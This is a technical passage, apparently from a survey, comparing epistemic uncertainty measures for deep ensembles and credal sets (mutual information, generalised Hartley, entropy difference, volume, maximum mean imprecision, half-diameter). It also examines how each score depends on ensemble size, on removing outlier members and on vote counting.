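Sale and colleagues prove that the measure meets all of their criteria, which differ from those of Wimmer and colleagues on the main point of dispute. Sale and colleagues require only *total* uncertainty to be highest for the uniform distribution over the simplex. When every candidate prediction is certain, so that no aleatoric uncertainty remains, they want epistemic uncertainty to be highest for an even split among the classes. This is the 0-or-1 case that looked like a failure of MI, but they intend the measure to reach its maximum there. With two classes, predictions spread uniformly over the simplex score half of the maximum, a larger share than with MI or variance.

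The score uses distances without squaring them, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. If four of five members predict 0.99 and the fifth predicts 0.01, the Wasserstein score is 40% of its value for an even split, compared with 64% for variance and 71% for MI. The score also misses some kinds of spreading, because moving two members outwards and two inwards by the same amount leaves the mean distance to the median unchanged. For example, it is 0.1 both for four members at 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and for four at 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, although variance and MI both double from the first set to the second.

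In 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues proposed another measure for weighted predictions, which Sale and colleagues discuss. It also uses the KL divergence, but compares members with each other instead of with their average prediction. The score is the expected divergence of the first member from the second when two are drawn at random with replacement. The three-member example scores 0.219 bits, about twice its MI. However, the score has no upper limit. If one member predicts 50/50 and another gives the second class a probability of one in a million, the score is 2.5 bits, more than the entropy of any two-class outcome, while MI is 0.31 bits. A network that is slightly more overconfident than the others can therefore dominate the ranking.

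### Entropy difference

The remaining measures treat the members as corners of a credal set. *Entropy difference* is the highest minus the lowest entropy that any distribution in the set has:

$$S^*-S_* = \max_{p} H(p) - \min_{p} H(p).$$

Like the split with GH, this split takes the highest entropy as the total uncertainty, but it takes the lowest entropy as the aleatoric part and the difference as the epistemic part. In the three-member example, the epistemic part for the hull is 1.553 − 1.157, or about 0.40 bits. The interval set also contains the flatter vector (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which raises the maximum entropy to 1.571 bits and the epistemic part to 0.41 bits.

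With two classes, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy depends only on the interval's endpoints and whether it contains 0.5. For an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, entropy ranges from 0.97 to 1 bit, a difference of 0.03 bits. An interval from 0.8 to 1.0 is just as wide, but its entropy ranges from 0 to 0.72 bits, so the difference is about 25 times as large. For two members predicting the endpoints, MI is also higher in the second case, but by a factor of less than four. The entropy difference can even be larger for a narrow interval than for a much wider one. It is 0.47 bits for 0.9 to 1.0, but 0.12 bits for 0.3 to 0.7.

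This happens because the measure quantifies how unsure we are about the amount of randomness in the outcome, rather than about the probability itself. Any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 makes the outcome close to a coin toss, so the score is low even if we don't know where in that range the probability lies. Extending an interval from 0.01 to 0.5 up to 0.99 likewise leaves the score at 0.92 bits, because it adds no new entropy values.

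The entropy difference can't shrink when the credal set grows, because a larger set has a maximum at least as high and a minimum at least as low. It is zero only if all members agree exactly, because a mixture of two different vectors always has more entropy than the less uncertain of the two. Some published criticism of the measure therefore goes too far. Chau and colleagues list it as failing monotonicity, and Hofman and colleagues write that measures obtained by subtraction violate most of the desirable properties. The serious objections are that the difference depends on location and, as González-García and colleagues point out, that it is a residual without a clear meaning of its own.

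A further drawback is the computation required. On the hull, the lowest entropy is always that of some member, but finding the highest requires an iterative search over weighted averages of the members. On the interval set, the highest entropy is easy to find, since one can give every class the same probability, move any value that violates a limit to that limit, and adjust the common value until the total is 1. The lowest is harder to find because it lies at one of the set's corners, which can be very numerous when there are many classes.

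### Volume

Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, conclude that the volume of a credal set is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty for two classes but not for more. Using volume this way assumes that a larger set means less knowledge. With two classes, the volume is the length of an interval, which is proportional to GH. With three classes, it is an area. In the three-member example, the hull covers 6% of the triangle of all probability vectors, and the interval set covers 8%.

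Area is zero whenever the set is flat, even if the members disagree strongly. Suppose there are three classes, and one member is certain of class 1 while another is certain of class 2. The two disagree as much as possible, but their hull is a whole side of the triangle, which has no area. Volume in effect multiplies a set's extents in all directions, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. Sale and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of triangles whose height shrinks to zero. The area also falls to zero, although the base, and with it the epistemic uncertainty, remains.

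The convex hull of a deep ensemble's predictions normally has zero volume. Two points span at most a line, three points a triangle, and M points a shape with at most M − 1 dimensions, while the simplex of K classes has K − 1 dimensions. If M is at most K − 1, the hull is therefore flat and its volume is zero at every input, whatever the members predict. For example, five members on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 span at most four of nine dimensions, so the volume would be zero for every photograph.

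The interval set has positive volume as long as the members differ at least slightly on every class, which removes the exact zeros. The volume can still be misleadingly small, because each class on which the members nearly agree makes the set thin in one direction, and these small widths multiply. For example, if an ensemble is split between "cat" and "dog" but nearly unanimous about the other eight classes, the volume is extremely small, even though a score should detect this kind of split.

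One could instead measure each set in its own dimension, using length for lines and area for triangles. Sale and colleagues show that such a measure is neither monotone nor continuous. For example, a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.025, but its base, a smaller credal set, has a length of 0.5. They also try replacing a flat set with a full-dimensional one of similar size, but the resulting measure is still not continuous.

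They also object that volume becomes fragile when there are many classes, because most of it lies close to the boundary. Shrinking a set by 5% in every direction removes 37% of its volume with ten classes and 99.4% with 100. Since the boundary of an ensemble's credal set depends partly on the random seeds, volume is a poor measure even when it isn't zero.

### Maximum mean imprecision

*Maximum mean imprecision* (MMI) looks for the one set of classes whose probability is most in doubt. With $\nu(A)$ for the lower probability of a set of classes $A$ and $\overline{\nu}(A)$ for its upper probability,

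$$\mathrm{MMI} = \max_{A}\,\big(\overline{\nu}(A) - \nu(A)\big).$$

In the three-member example, the widest gap for a single class is 0.3, for classes 1 and 3. A pair of classes has the same gap as the remaining class, so MMI is 0.3. In their general definition, Chau and colleagues assign a value to each class and compare an optimistic with a pessimistic average, which explains the name. The version for classifiers allows only the values 0 and 1.

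MMI's scale is easy to interpret. Chau and colleagues show that MMI is exactly 0.1 when the class probabilities are known, except that up to 10% of cases come from a source about which nothing is known. The measure is between 0 and 1, is zero for a single distribution, and never falls when the credal set grows. With two classes, it equals GH in bits.

Chau and colleagues describe the exact computation as expensive because it has to go through $2^K$ sets of classes, and they offer an upper limit that takes only one pass over the classes:

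$$\mathrm{MMI} \le 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} l_k,$$

where $l_k$ is the members' lowest probability for class $k$. The limit comes from the same enlarged credal set as the upper limit on GH. It is the smallest share of unknown cases that would account for everything the members predict. In the three-member example it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the exact value. For two members it is always exact. With more members it can be far too high. If ten members each rule out a different one of ten classes and share the probability evenly among the other nine, the limit is 1 but MMI is only 0.11.

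Fortunately, an ensemble's hull rarely needs the limit. For any set $A$, one member gives it the highest probability and another gives it the lowest. MMI is therefore the largest gap over all sets and all pairs of members, and one can just as well go through the pairs first. For a given pair, the set with the largest gap contains the classes to which the first member gives more probability than the second, and the gap is the total variation distance between them. So

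$$\mathrm{MMI} = \max_{i,j}\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_i(k)-p_j(k)|.$$

González-García and colleagues prove this identity. Ten members form 45 pairs, so 100 classes require only 4,500 subtractions. Chau and colleagues used the hulls of ten models, so the identity would have given them exact values even with 100 classes. The identity doesn't apply to the interval set that Wang and colleagues use, because two corners of that set can be further apart than any two members.

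The identity also shows that MMI depends only on the two members that are furthest apart, so it doesn't measure how many classes are in dispute. Two members that are certain of different classes already produce the maximum of 1, and ten members that are each certain of a different class produce the same score. GH is 1 bit in the first case and 3.32 bits in the second. A doctor who needs to know whether two diagnoses or ten are still open can't learn this from MMI.

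### Half the diameter of the credal set

González-García and colleagues define total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, as distances in the simplex, rather than obtaining any of them by subtraction. *Total uncertainty* is the distance from the credal set to the nearest corner, measured from the point in the set furthest from that corner. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is a range, because each distribution in the set has its own distance to its nearest corner. *Epistemic uncertainty* is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set.

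With total variation as the distance, these become

$$\mathrm{TU} = 1 - \max_k l_k,\qquad \mathrm{AU}(p) = 1 - \max_k p(k),\qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{1}{4}\max_{i,j}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_i(k)-p_j(k)|.$$

The first two can be read as error rates. If $p$ is the true distribution, someone who always names the most probable class is wrong with probability AU. TU is the highest error rate that the credal set allows for someone who always names the safest class. In the three-member example, naming class 1 is wrong at most 60% of the time, the aleatoric range runs from 0.3 to 0.6, and the epistemic score is 0.15.

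The lower end of the aleatoric range is always the score of a single member, but the upper end may be the score of an average of members. For example, if two members predict 90/10 and 10/90, each has an aleatoric score of 0.1, while their average has a score of 0.5. Finding the upper end therefore takes a small optimisation when the members disagree about the top class. The epistemic score can be computed without optimisation, by taking the largest distance between any two members.

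The factor of one half ensures that the epistemic score can't exceed the total, because if every distribution in the set is within a distance TU of one corner, any two of them are at most 2 × TU apart. It also makes the epistemic score exactly half of the hull's MMI, so both measures rank inputs identically and a threshold for the epistemic score is half the equivalent threshold for MMI. González-García and colleagues criticise MMI because it can't distinguish two credal sets that have the same lower and upper probabilities, but their own measure has the same limitation when it uses total variation. They add the short computation, the two companion scores and the option of another distance.

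The choice of distance matters when some errors are worse than others. Total variation treats all classes as equally different, so two members that assign all their probability to adjacent grades of a disease are as far apart as two that assign it to the mildest and most severe grades. A distance that accounts for the order of the grades would place the second pair further apart. González-García and colleagues suggest this for ordered or hierarchical labels but test only total variation.

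The timing comparison used ten random forests on 59 tabular datasets with at most ten classes. Scoring a whole test set took on average 0.004 seconds for half the diameter, 8.7 seconds for GH and 9.3 seconds for the entropy difference. Part of GH's time is due to the slow form of Möbius inversion. On five datasets with more classes, half the diameter took 0.018 seconds and the entropy difference took 11.7 seconds. The comparison gives no time for GH on these five datasets.

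Because the measure depends on the two members that are furthest apart, a single bad network can also distort it. González-García and colleagues added a member that predicted one fixed class with certainty for every image. The largest distance then nearly always involved this member. Suppose the fixed class is "shirt". If the other members confidently predict "boot" and give "shirt" a probability of 0.01, the distance is 0.99. If they all give the same, less certain prediction, with a probability of 0.4 for "shirt", the distance is at most 0.6. The measure therefore gives the easy image a higher uncertainty score than the hard one.

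They attribute this to the credal set rather than the measure, since any score computed from a flawed set will also be flawed. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because they also found that their measures were more sensitive to the bad member than the entropy and Hartley measures were. A user can guard against this by checking which pair of members produces the maximum. If the same network appears in nearly every such pair, the score mostly reflects that network.

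### The measures side by side

In the table, a measure is *monotone* if enlarging the credal set, or adding a member, can never lower it. The last column shows whether the score changes when all the members' vectors shift by the same amounts. The table gives the amount of computation for one input, leaving out constant factors.

| Measure | Reading of the ensemble | Three-member example | Cost | Monotone | Depends on location |
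|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Weighted | 0.110 bits | $MK$ | No | Yes, higher near the edge |
| Mean pairwise KL divergence | Weighted | 0.219 bits | $MK$ | No | Yes, without limit near the edge |
| Label-wise variance | Weighted | 0.044 | $MK$ | No | No |
| Wasserstein distance, divided by M | Weighted | 0.167 | $MK\log(MK)$, by sorting | No | No |
| Generalised Hartley measure | Credal set | 0.417 bits | $(M+K)\,2^K$ | Yes | No |
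| Entropy difference | Credal set | 0.40 bits (hull), 0.41 (interval set) | $MK$ per step of a search (hull) | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Volume | Credal set | 6% of the simplex (hull), 8% (interval set) | Rises steeply with K; always zero for a hull with M < K | Yes | No |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Credal set | 0.3 | $M^2K$ (hull), up to $2^K$ sets (interval set) | Yes | No |
| Its linear-time upper limit | Credal set | 0.3 | $MK$ | Yes | No |
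| Half the diameter | Credal set | 0.15 | $M^2K$ (hull) | Yes | No |

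## How the number of members changes each score

Increasing an ensemble from five members to ten raises most of its scores, even if the data and the networks' design stay the same. Mutual information (MI) rises by a modest, roughly predictable amount and then levels off. The generalised Hartley measure (GH) can keep rising as long as new members' predictions fall outside the range of the existing ones. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of members.

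### Why small ensembles understate mutual information

With the training data and procedure fixed, the members' predictions at an input are independent draws from the distribution of predictions over all seeds. Let $p^*$ be the mean of this distribution, which an ensemble's average prediction would reach with infinitely many members, and let $\mathrm{MI}_\infty$ be the distribution's mutual information. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also define an ensemble's MI as an expectation over seeds, which a finite ensemble only approximates.

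The identity behind Sibson's result splits the members' mean KL divergence from any vector $c$ into their MI and the divergence of their average from $c$. Set $c = p^*$ and average over all possible ensembles of size M. The mean divergence of a member from $p^*$ is $\mathrm{MI}_\infty$, so

$$\mathrm{MI}_\infty = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}_M] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p_M\,\|\,p^*)\big].$$

The expected score is too low by the mean divergence of the M-member average from the true average. An average of M independent draws has 1/M of the variance of one draw, and when the members nearly agree, divergence is proportional to variance. The shortfall is then about $\mathrm{MI}_\infty/M$, which gives

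$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}_M] \approx \Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\mathrm{MI}_\infty.$$

Mutual information is about 20% too low with five members and 10% with ten. The members' mean entropy has no such bias, so total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, is too low by the same number of bits.

The shortfall also measures how far the ensemble's average prediction, which the user deploys, is from the average over all seeds. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data. That may be true of the averaged prediction, but MI won't show it, because adding members raises the expected MI.

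The rule can be checked on an input where half of all training runs give the first of two classes a probability of 0 and the other half give it a probability of 1. As the number of members grows, the MI approaches 1 bit. With two members, the MI is 0 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they disagree. Each happens half of the time, so the expected MI is 0.5 bits.

| Members | Expected MI (bits) | Rule of 1 − 1/M |
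|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In this example MI is the entropy of a vote count, because each member is certain. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) restates the standard correction for this case. With n observations spread over r classes, the estimated entropy is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats. For five votes on two classes this is 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, close to the true shortfall of 0.17 bits. The paper's correction for MI has the opposite sign and doesn't apply to ensembles. It is for two variables whose joint frequencies come from counts. Chance patterns make such variables look related, so their estimated MI is too high.

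### Correcting the bias

Multiplying MI by M/(M − 1) removes the bias when the members nearly agree. The factor is the same for every input, so it can't change how one ensemble ranks its inputs. It is useful only for comparing values from ensembles of different sizes.

The correction is exact for label-wise variance, whatever the distribution of the predictions, and also for the mean pairwise KL divergence. When two members are drawn with replacement, they are the same member with probability 1/M. Such a pair contributes zero, which lowers the expected score by a fraction 1/M.

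No correction can remove the bias in MI exactly in general, because the expected value of any formula applied to M draws is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible draws, and entropy isn't a polynomial. *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* describes a similar limit for counts, where only whole-number powers of a probability have unbiased estimators.

The corrected value can be too high or too low. If five members split three to two between 0 and 1, MI is 0.971 bits and the corrected value is 1.21 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two classes. With many classes, the corrected value can be far too low. If every training run is certain of one class, chosen at random from 1,000, MI approaches 9.97 bits as members are added. Five members can reach at most 2.32 bits, which the correction raises to only 2.90.

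Noise is a bigger problem than bias when scoring single inputs. If there are two classes and the members' probabilities are roughly normally distributed with a small spread, the standard deviation of MI across ensembles is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ times its mean. That is 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 20% with fifty. A second five-member ensemble trained with new seeds could easily give the same input half or twice the score. Multiplying the scores by 5/4 to correct the bias would not remove this variation.

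### Credal scores keep growing

An extra member can never lower GH, which for two classes is just the width of the interval that the predictions span. If the predictions are uniform between 0 and 1, M members cut the line into M + 1 gaps with the same expected length, 1/(M + 1). The width includes all of the gaps except the two at the ends, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GH}_M] = \frac{M-1}{M+1}.$$

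The last column below shows the expected width, in standard deviations, for normally distributed predictions. It applies as long as the predictions stay well away from 0 and 1.

| Members | MI as a share of its limit (members nearly agree) | Width, uniform predictions | Width, normal predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.82 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.90 | 3.73 |
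| 100 | 99% | 0.98 | 5.02 |

Going from five members to ten widens the interval by 23% if the predictions are uniform and by 32% if they are normal. A correction factor for GH would therefore require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, because five members are too few to estimate it.

A wide interval is justified when predictions are uniform, but the width also tends to its maximum when predictions are highly concentrated, provided that an occasional one can fall anywhere. Suppose 99% of training runs give a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and the remaining 1% give any probability from 0 to 1. An ensemble of five has a 95% chance of containing only runs from the first group, and its width is then about 0.07. With 1,000 members the expected width is 0.80, and with 10,000 it is 0.98. MI for the same distribution settles at about 0.005 bits, close to its minimum of 0, even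 as the width approaches its maximum of 1.

Ensembles in practice have about five to twenty members, so how fast a score rises as members are added matters more than its limit. In this range, GH still rises noticeably, as do the other monotone scores, such as the entropy difference and maximum mean imprecision.

### One member against the rest

A lone dissenter separates the two families of measures most clearly. Suppose one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.1 and all the others give it 0.9:

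| Members | MI (bits) | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance, divided by M | GH (bits) | Entropy difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

As the majority grows, the weighted scores fall and the credal scores stay the same. Both behaviours are defensible. A single member that disagrees with the other forty-nine is evidence that the training procedure rarely gives that member's answer, so MI is low. GH doesn't fall, because the procedure can still give that answer, however rarely.

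In practice the number of dissenters grows with the ensemble. If each training run has a 10% chance of dissenting, the expected scores are:

| Members | Chance of at least one dissenter | Expected MI (bits) | Expected GH (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 99% | about 0.21 | 0.80 |

Expected MI changes little with the number of members, but the MI of a single five-member ensemble can be far from it. If 10% of runs dissent, there is a 59% chance that all five members agree and both scores are zero. Otherwise MI is at least 0.36 bits, well above the 0.21 bits it approaches as members are added. Five members can't show a 10% share of dissent, because the smallest nonzero share they can show is 20%.

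MI is the better choice for measuring how much typical training runs disagree, as in active learning, where one odd network shouldn't determine which examples an annotator labels. GH makes more sense when overlooking an alternative would have serious consequences. For example, a hospital might want a person to examine a scan if even one competent network detects a tumour. Using GH this way requires trusting every member and fixing M in advance, because a large enough ensemble may contain a member that disagrees with the rest on almost any scan.

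### What published tests of ensemble size found

Published results seem to conflict on whether ensemble size affects the scores. Wimmer and colleagues varied the number of members M from 2 to 50 on tabular data and found the entropy-based scores fairly stable. For their image classifiers, they averaged the scores over all 252 possible groups of five from the ten networks. They call these results quite robust too, except in some very noisy settings.

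Their own numbers show the bias clearly. For the deep ensemble trained on all of CIFAR-10, MI averaged 0.0585 with five members, 17% below the 0.0706 with ten. Across all their deep-ensemble experiments it was between 11% and 17% lower, whereas the rule predicts 0.8/0.9, or 11% lower. The members' mean entropy was almost the same, at 0.0480 and 0.0482. (Over all groups of five it should match exactly, so a small error in the averaging probably explains 0.4% of the gap.)

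A likely reason why the gap often exceeded 11% is that a single member sometimes disagreed with all the others. If ten members are each certain of their prediction and split five to five, groups of five have an average MI 9% below that of all ten. If they split nine to one, the average is 23% below, because half of the groups leave out the member that disagrees. The gap was largest for the Laplace approximation trained on 1% of MNIST, where MI was 24% lower with five samples than with ten. Its predictions were scattered over many classes, so the upper limit on MI, $\log_2 M$, mattered more. "Robust" is a fair description if the aim is to compare training sets, since MI ranged from 0.07 to 0.33 across them, but it doesn't justify keeping the same threshold after doubling the ensemble.

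Interval widths grow much faster as members are added. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) attach several small prediction heads to one frozen language model to predict concepts such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. They take the lowest and highest probability across heads as an interval.

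| Heads | Mean interval width | Correlation of the heads' variance with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.156 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.195 | 0.318 |

The interval width grew by 74% when the number of heads rose from five to twenty. It would grow by 61% if the heads were independent normal draws, so most of the growth can be explained by the larger number of heads alone. The width's correlation with errors barely improved, which suggests that the wider intervals contained little new information about which predictions were wrong.

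These heads are not a deep ensemble, because they share an encoder and differ by design in capacity and dropout. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave all heads the same settings, the mean width fell to 0.023, so variety among the heads mattered more than their number. With a single head, the lowest and highest predictions are the same, so the width should be zero. The published value is 0.034, which casts some doubt on the exact values.

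Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, report that about three members are enough for stable results. The stable quantity is the size of a *label region*, a set of labels meant to contain the right one with 95% probability. On CIFAR-10, the region averaged 6.80 labels with three, seven or ten members. On CIFAR-100, it already contained almost 99 of the 100 labels with three members, so it could hardly grow.

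The entropy difference in the same experiment did not level off as members were added. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.62 with three members, 2.47 with seven and 2.82 with ten. This is consistent with a monotone score, but the numbers look unreliable. The published mean with five members is 0.0000, which would require all five networks to agree on essentially every image. From seven members to ten, the score rose by 0.357 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is the natural logarithm of 10/7. Two such different datasets are unlikely to show the same increase by chance, so the computed score probably contains a term that depends only on the number of members.

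A credal set can stop growing as members are added if something other than the random seeds sets its boundary. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, each member trains only until it fits the data to a preset degree. These degrees are evenly spaced between a chosen minimum α and the best fit, so extra members mostly fill in the space between existing ones. The paper tested 1 to 50 members on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and measured the credal set's size and how often it contained the annotators' distribution. The trade-off between the two stabilised at around 20 members.

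The tests don't contradict each other much. Average MI approaches a limit and gets most of the way to it with five members. The width of an interval doesn't get close to a limit at practical ensemble sizes, while a label region can reach its maximum size immediately.

None of these tests shows that MI approaches the full epistemic uncertainty as M grows. Adding members only brings MI closer to its limit over seeds, but a different sample of training data would also have produced different networks. Jain and Bates estimated the uncertainty due to the data sample by training ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the training data. Across four tasks, it was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty due to seeds.

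These ratios are probably too high because the ensembles were small, with four members on ImageNet and ten on the other tasks. Averaging over M seeds leaves 1/M of the variance due to seeds, which the calculation counts as an effect of the data. If every ensemble had its own seeds, the ratio is too high by about 1/M. For ImageNet, correcting this would lower the published 0.50 to about 0.25, which would strengthen Jain and Bates's conclusion that seeds account for most of the uncertainty.

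### Removing extreme members

Removing extreme members can keep one bad network from determining a credal score. One method averages the predictions at each input, ranks the members by their distance from that average and drops a chosen percentage of the members, starting with the furthest. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), for example, starts with 20 members and keeps the closest 12.

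This makes a credal score less sensitive to M, but it removes the dissent that credal scores are good at keeping. In the lone-dissenter example, dropping the furthest fifth of five members reduces GH from 0.8 to zero. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* measured the cost on CIFAR-10 ensembles, using the entropy difference to tell familiar images from photographs of house numbers:

| Share of members dropped | Chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one |
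|---|---|
| None | 95.5% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 40% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 50.0% |

The results got worse with each step on all five sets of unfamiliar images. In the last row, the credal set has shrunk to a single prediction, so every image scores zero. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* therefore keeps all ten ensemble members.

The alternative is to judge members by how well they fit the data, and not by how unusual their prediction is. The *relative likelihood* of a network $h$ is

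$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{L(h_{\text{best}})},$$

where the likelihood $L$ is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels in the training data. A user would drop every member with $\gamma(h)$ below a threshold α, once and for all inputs. This should catch a broken network that always predicts "shirt", and keep a network that fits the data as well as the others but disagrees about an unusual image.

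*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* uses the ratio to decide when to stop training each member, so removing finished networks is an adaptation of its idea. Caprio and colleagues propose this kind of removal as future work, with thresholds of 0.75 or 0.95. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing M by training one network and shifting its logits up and down, one class at a time, for as long as the relative likelihood stays above α. The width of the interval then depends on α, which the user sets explicitly, rather than on the number of seeds trained.

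Taken literally, the formula is far too strict for a large dataset, because a product over 50,000 images turns tiny differences into huge ratios. A network whose mean loss is 0.001 nats worse than the best one's has a relative likelihood of $e^{-50}$, so a threshold of 0.75 would usually leave only one member. The relative-likelihood paper can't be using the ratio this way, because one of its CIFAR-10 members with a target of 0.2 was 49% accurate, compared with 94% for the best model. Its values are more consistent with a ratio per example, which is $e^{-g}$ for a gap of $g$ nats in mean loss. A threshold of 0.95 then allows a gap of 0.05 nats, and a threshold of 0.75 allows 0.29. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so it seems sensible to compute the gap on held-out data.

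Some evidence suggests that badly fitting members do harm. In the same paper, credal sets whose members all trained to the best fit ranked unfamiliar house-number images as more uncertain than familiar images 94.8% of the time. The figure was 58.2% when α was 0.2, because members that fit poorly disagree about familiar images too. But those members were undertrained on purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary ensembles, whose members usually fit about equally well. In such ensembles, removing members by likelihood will change little, and it won't stop GH from growing, because well-fitting networks can still make any prediction on an unfamiliar input.

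### Choosing and reporting M

Ensembles must have the same number of members when their credal scores are compared, and preferably when their MI is compared too. If one ensemble has ten members and another has five, the larger one's scores can be averaged over groups of five members to make the comparison fair. The number of members also matters within a single system. If a server sometimes skips a slow network and uses the remaining four, GH on those inputs can only stay the same or fall, so they can look safer than they are.

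Five members may be enough for a good averaged prediction but too few for a reliable score at single inputs. A user can check this by training ten members, splitting them into two groups of five, and computing the rank correlation between the two groups' scores. Ten members allow 126 such splits, and averaging the correlation over several of them gives a steadier result. A low correlation means that the ranking depends largely on the seeds and that five members are too few. The check requires five extra training runs, but the user can keep all ten networks.

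Overlapping groups drawn from one ensemble are useful for plotting the score against the number of members, M, since ten members contain 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 252 groups of five. They are less suitable for measuring noise, because two groups of five from the same ten networks share 2.5 members on average. For a score that behaves like an average, this makes the standard deviation across groups too small by a factor of about 1.4. If the score is still climbing steeply at the largest M, its value is meaningful only for that M.

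Any threshold needs to be reset when M changes. Increasing M from five to ten raised MI by about 21% in Wimmer and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, and it raises the expected width of a two-class interval by 23% if predictions are uniformly distributed and 32% if they are normally distributed. With the old threshold, the classifier would decline more inputs. It is safer to define the threshold by the share of familiar held-out inputs that the classifier may decline, such as 5%, and to recompute it for each new ensemble, even one of the same size trained with new seeds.

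Papers should report each score with M, the logarithm base, the type of credal set if there is one, and any rule for removing members. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses 10 members, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* uses 20, and Wang and colleagues used 5 for their CIFAR-100 tests, so readers can't compare their credal scores directly even where the formula is the same.

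## What the scores miss about disagreement between models

Mutual information (MI) and the generalised Hartley measure (GH) depend on how far apart the members' probabilities are, not on whether a decision boundary lies between them. An ensemble can therefore score higher on an input where its members all choose the same label than on one where they choose different labels. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, they choose different labels, but MI is only 0.007 bits and GH is 0.10 bits. If they give it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, both choose the first class, but MI is 0.21 bits and GH is 0.39 bits.

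### Counting votes

A vote count fills this gap. Each member votes for its most probable class, and the user reports the share of members that vote against the ensemble's answer. In the three-member example, this share is zero if the tie in member 3's prediction goes to class 1, even though MI is 0.110 bits and GH is 0.417.

With two classes, a high enough score means that the vote is split. If every member gives the same class at least 0.5, GH can't exceed 0.5 bits and MI can't exceed 0.32 bits. MI reaches that limit when three of five members are certain of the class and the other two predict 50/50. With a low score, the vote may be split or unanimous, because members that give a class probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 vote differently but have almost no spread.

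The vote share is worth reporting whenever a system acts on the label alone. Suppose a bank uses a single network to approve or refuse loans. The share of ensemble members that would refuse an applicant estimates how often training with a new random seed would lead to a refusal, which the applicant could reasonably want to know. MI doesn't estimate this frequency. The vote share is a coarse estimate, since five members can only give multiples of 20%.

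If the threshold for acting isn't 50%, the members' votes should be counted by action rather than by label. For example, if a clinic treats everyone whose probability of disease is above 0.1, members that predict 0.05 and 0.15 both label the patient healthy, but only the second prediction leads to treatment.

Votes can't replace the scores because they discard each member's confidence, which was also the problem with query by committee in the tests by Houlsby and colleagues. Votes and scores are more useful together. If the vote is split but the score is low, the members give similar probabilities, and the top classes are nearly tied. When a unanimous vote comes with a high score, the predicted class is stable but its probability isn't, so anyone who weighs the cost of an error against that probability should be careful.

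### Disagreement across several inputs

Pointwise scores also don't show whether the members disagree in the same way at different inputs. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives the first class a probability of 0.9 at each of two inputs while the other gives it 0.1 at both. A second ensemble has four members, which cover every combination of 0.9 and 0.1 at the two inputs. All the pointwise scores are identical in the two ensembles, but only in the two-member ensemble does a label at the first input help predict the label at the second.

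The *joint* MI measures how much we would learn about which member is right by seeing the labels of several inputs together. We compute it by multiplying each member's probabilities across the inputs, which gives a probability for every combination of labels, and applying the usual MI formula to the results. In the two-member ensemble, the first member gives the four combinations probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second gives them the same values in reverse order. The average of these two distributions has an entropy of 1.68 bits and each distribution alone has 0.94, so the joint MI is 0.74 bits.

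| | Two members | Four members |
|---|---|---|
| MI at each input (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sum over both inputs (bits) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Joint MI (bits) | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Probability that both labels are the first class | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In the two-member ensemble, adding the two pointwise scores counts 0.32 bits twice. As *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out, this excess is always the *total correlation* of the labels, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy (here 2 − 1.68).

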